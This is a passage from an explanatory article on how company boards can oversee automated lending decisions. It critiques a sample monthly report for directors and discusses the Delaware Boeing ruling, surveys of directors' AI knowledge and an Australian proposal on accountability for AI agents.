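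A director of the lender may therefore be legally safer not knowing about an error than knowing about it and doing nothing. That is a poor incentive, and the duties to control information and to set up a reporting system are meant to counter it. But a board could meet both duties with a monthly report that contains only the number of decisions and the system's uptime, which would not show whether the decisions were right.

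How much a court would expect of directors also depends on the business. Debevoise advises boards to assign clear responsibility for each "mission-critical" risk. Automated lending is surely critical to a lender, but software that sorts job applications may not be critical to a furniture shop, even if it treats thousands of applicants unfairly.

### A one-page report for directors

The lender's board could use a monthly page like the one below. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals for a random sample. The last column gives a name and a date wherever something needs doing because, according to Debevoise, it helped in the Boeing case that the board's records covered the diagnosis, the person responsible and the response as well as the risk.

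| Measure | September | October | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 950,000 | 1,000,000, including 400,000 refusals | None needed |
| Wrong decisions in a sample of 3,000 | 3, or 0.1% (0.02% to 0.29%) | 9, or 0.3% (0.14% to 0.57%) | Head of lending to trace all nine by 20 November |
| Flagged cases that reviewers changed | 700 of 10,000 (7%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | None needed |
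| Average time per review | 2 min 5 s | 2 min | None needed |
| Appeals that succeeded | 440 of 1,100 (40%) | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | Head of complaints to group them by cause by 20 November |
| Sampled decisions that staff could not explain from the log | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | Technology chief to restore missing policy versions by 30 November |
| Changes to rules and models | 6 | 14, all approved | Compliance officer to report on the largest by 20 November |

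Directors could read this in five minutes, but every line can mislead them.

The reported volume of decisions depends on what the company counts as a decision. Earnest rejected some people before they had submitted a full application. If the lender counts only completed applications, the report omits everyone rejected at that stage and any unfair rule that excluded them.

The number of errors found tripled from September to October, but this could be chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, 12 errors would split at least this unevenly between the two samples about one time in seven. The measured October rate may also be too low. If reviewers miss half of the errors they read, the true rate is nearer 0.6%, and decisions made under a bad policy may not count as errors at all.

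A healthy-looking override rate of 8% might come from one team that changed 780 of its 5,000 cases and another that changed only 20 of its 5,000. The second team may be rubber-stamping, or it may handle easier cases. Directors also need to know whether the changes led to better decisions.

The report should include the median review time. If 8,000 reviews took 15 seconds each and the other 2,000 took nine minutes each, the average would be two minutes, but the median would be 15 seconds.

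As with insurance denials, the success rate of appeals shows little about the people who did not appeal, who made up 99.7% of those refused in October. The rate can also fall when the company makes an improvement. If the lender made appealing easier, and 3,600 people appealed and 900 won, the success rate would drop from 40% to 25%, even though nearly twice as many wrong refusals would have been corrected.

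If 2% of the sampled decisions cannot be explained, the same is probably true of about 20,000 decisions that month. The lender could reduce that figure to zero by having the software enter "did not meet policy" on every refusal, so someone independent should decide whether an explanation is good enough.

Thirteen of the 14 rule changes might have altered the wording of letters, while the other turned 30,000 approvals into refusals. The lender could measure each change's effect by running the previous month's applications through the old and new rules and counting the results that differ. The list of changes may also omit a supplier's update to its model if nobody told the lender about it.

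A director could reasonably ask internal auditors to recalculate one line from the raw log each quarter, without telling managers in advance which one. This would take little of the board's time and make it harder for anyone to choose convenient definitions.

### Is a good procedure enough?

Debevoise considers the Boeing ruling reassuring for boards that identify the serious risks, set up proper oversight, engage with the reports and keep a record of doing so. It writes that such boards "can expect strong protection from oversight claims" even if something goes badly wrong. The firm advises companies and directors, so it has an interest in a reading that shows them how to avoid liability, but the reading fits the ruling.

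Courts usually leave business decisions to boards that made them honestly and with proper information, partly because judges see a decision after it has gone wrong, when the warning that mattered is easy to pick out from hundreds that did not. Judges are also not experts in building aircraft or running credit models. And if a court could treat every frank report as evidence against the directors who received it, directors would have good reason to ask for fewer reports.

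Critics can reply that a procedure is only a means to an end. The Boeing board already had its committee and regular safety reports when the panel came off. Justice Lee's account of board papers also suggests that a company can produce an impressive record of oversight without anyone understanding much. The problem may be worse for automated decisions, because software can produce reports as easily as it makes decisions. A lender could give its directors 40 accurate charts a month, none of which shows whether a decision was right.

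Making directors liable for every wrong decision would go too far. At a million decisions a month, even an excellent system would make hundreds of mistakes. It would be fairer to judge directors on whether the board regularly received at least one figure that could have shown the system was failing, and on what it did when that figure got worse. A judge could apply this test without ruling on how much error is acceptable in lending. It would also protect a board that had looked for errors and accepted a small number of them for stated reasons.

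Delaware's courts do not currently go that far. Since 2023 they have dismissed claims against several boards, but they have let some cases proceed where shareholders set out specific facts about ignored warnings. Shareholders usually seek those facts by requesting company records before they sue, and formal board materials have been especially important since the law changed in 2025. A shareholder of the lender would therefore be more likely to see the one-page report than the decision log behind it. If the report left out the error rate, the shareholder might never find the facts needed to sue.

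### What directors know about AI

Directors will get little from such a report if they do not understand it. Surveys provide more evidence on whether boards discuss AI than on whether directors could spot a misleading figure.

An AICD article cites Canadian research by Professor Michael Hartmann in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of their regular strategy discussions. Only a small minority received continuing training in AI. The article also cites PwC's 2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey, which found that two thirds of boards had not yet made AI part of their oversight. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, sells advice on AI. The article does not say who paid for the Canadian research.

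Both results suggest that many boards have been slow to deal with AI, but they measure habits more than knowledge. A board may ask good questions about refused loans without ever discussing AI strategy, and boards that discuss it at every meeting may be interested only in new products. Hartmann also found that the most technologically sophisticated boards were among the most cautious users of AI, so low use is not a sign of ignorance.

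AICD's interview research found that directors made limited use of AI themselves. Many had no access to their company's systems, faced restrictive policies or worried about legal risk. AICD represents directors, who have an interest in appearing careful, but Justice Lee thought the research worth reading closely.

A researcher could easily measure directors' knowledge more directly by giving them the lender's October report and asking whether the error rate had really risen, or what they can conclude from an average review time of two minutes. A company could test its own board the same way in half an hour, then train the directors on whatever they got wrong.

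### Australia's proposal on AI agents

The Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely, the committee wants the law to be able to hold people and companies accountable for what an AI agent does when it performs tasks they would otherwise be responsible for (Recommendation 22).

The recommendation does not specify who should answer for an unlawful refusal. It could be the employee who started the agent, the manager who set its limits or the directors who approved its use. If the law held only the company accountable, the shareholders might pay while everyone who made the decisions kept their jobs. The duty of care in *ASIC v Bekier* already applies to directors and officers, whether the company uses people or software. A regulator would still have to prove that a particular person had breached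 it.

The committee made more than 40 recommendations, and none is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also proposed an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to watch how the technology develops.

Boards do not have to wait for legislation. ValiDATA AI, which made a submission to the inquiry, lists five things that should be in place before an agent acts: identity, authority, constraints, evidence and recourse. The lender's directors could ask who approved each agent, what it may do without permission, and how a customer can get its decisions reversed. If nobody can answer these questions about an agent, the board could refuse to let it make loan decisions until somebody can.
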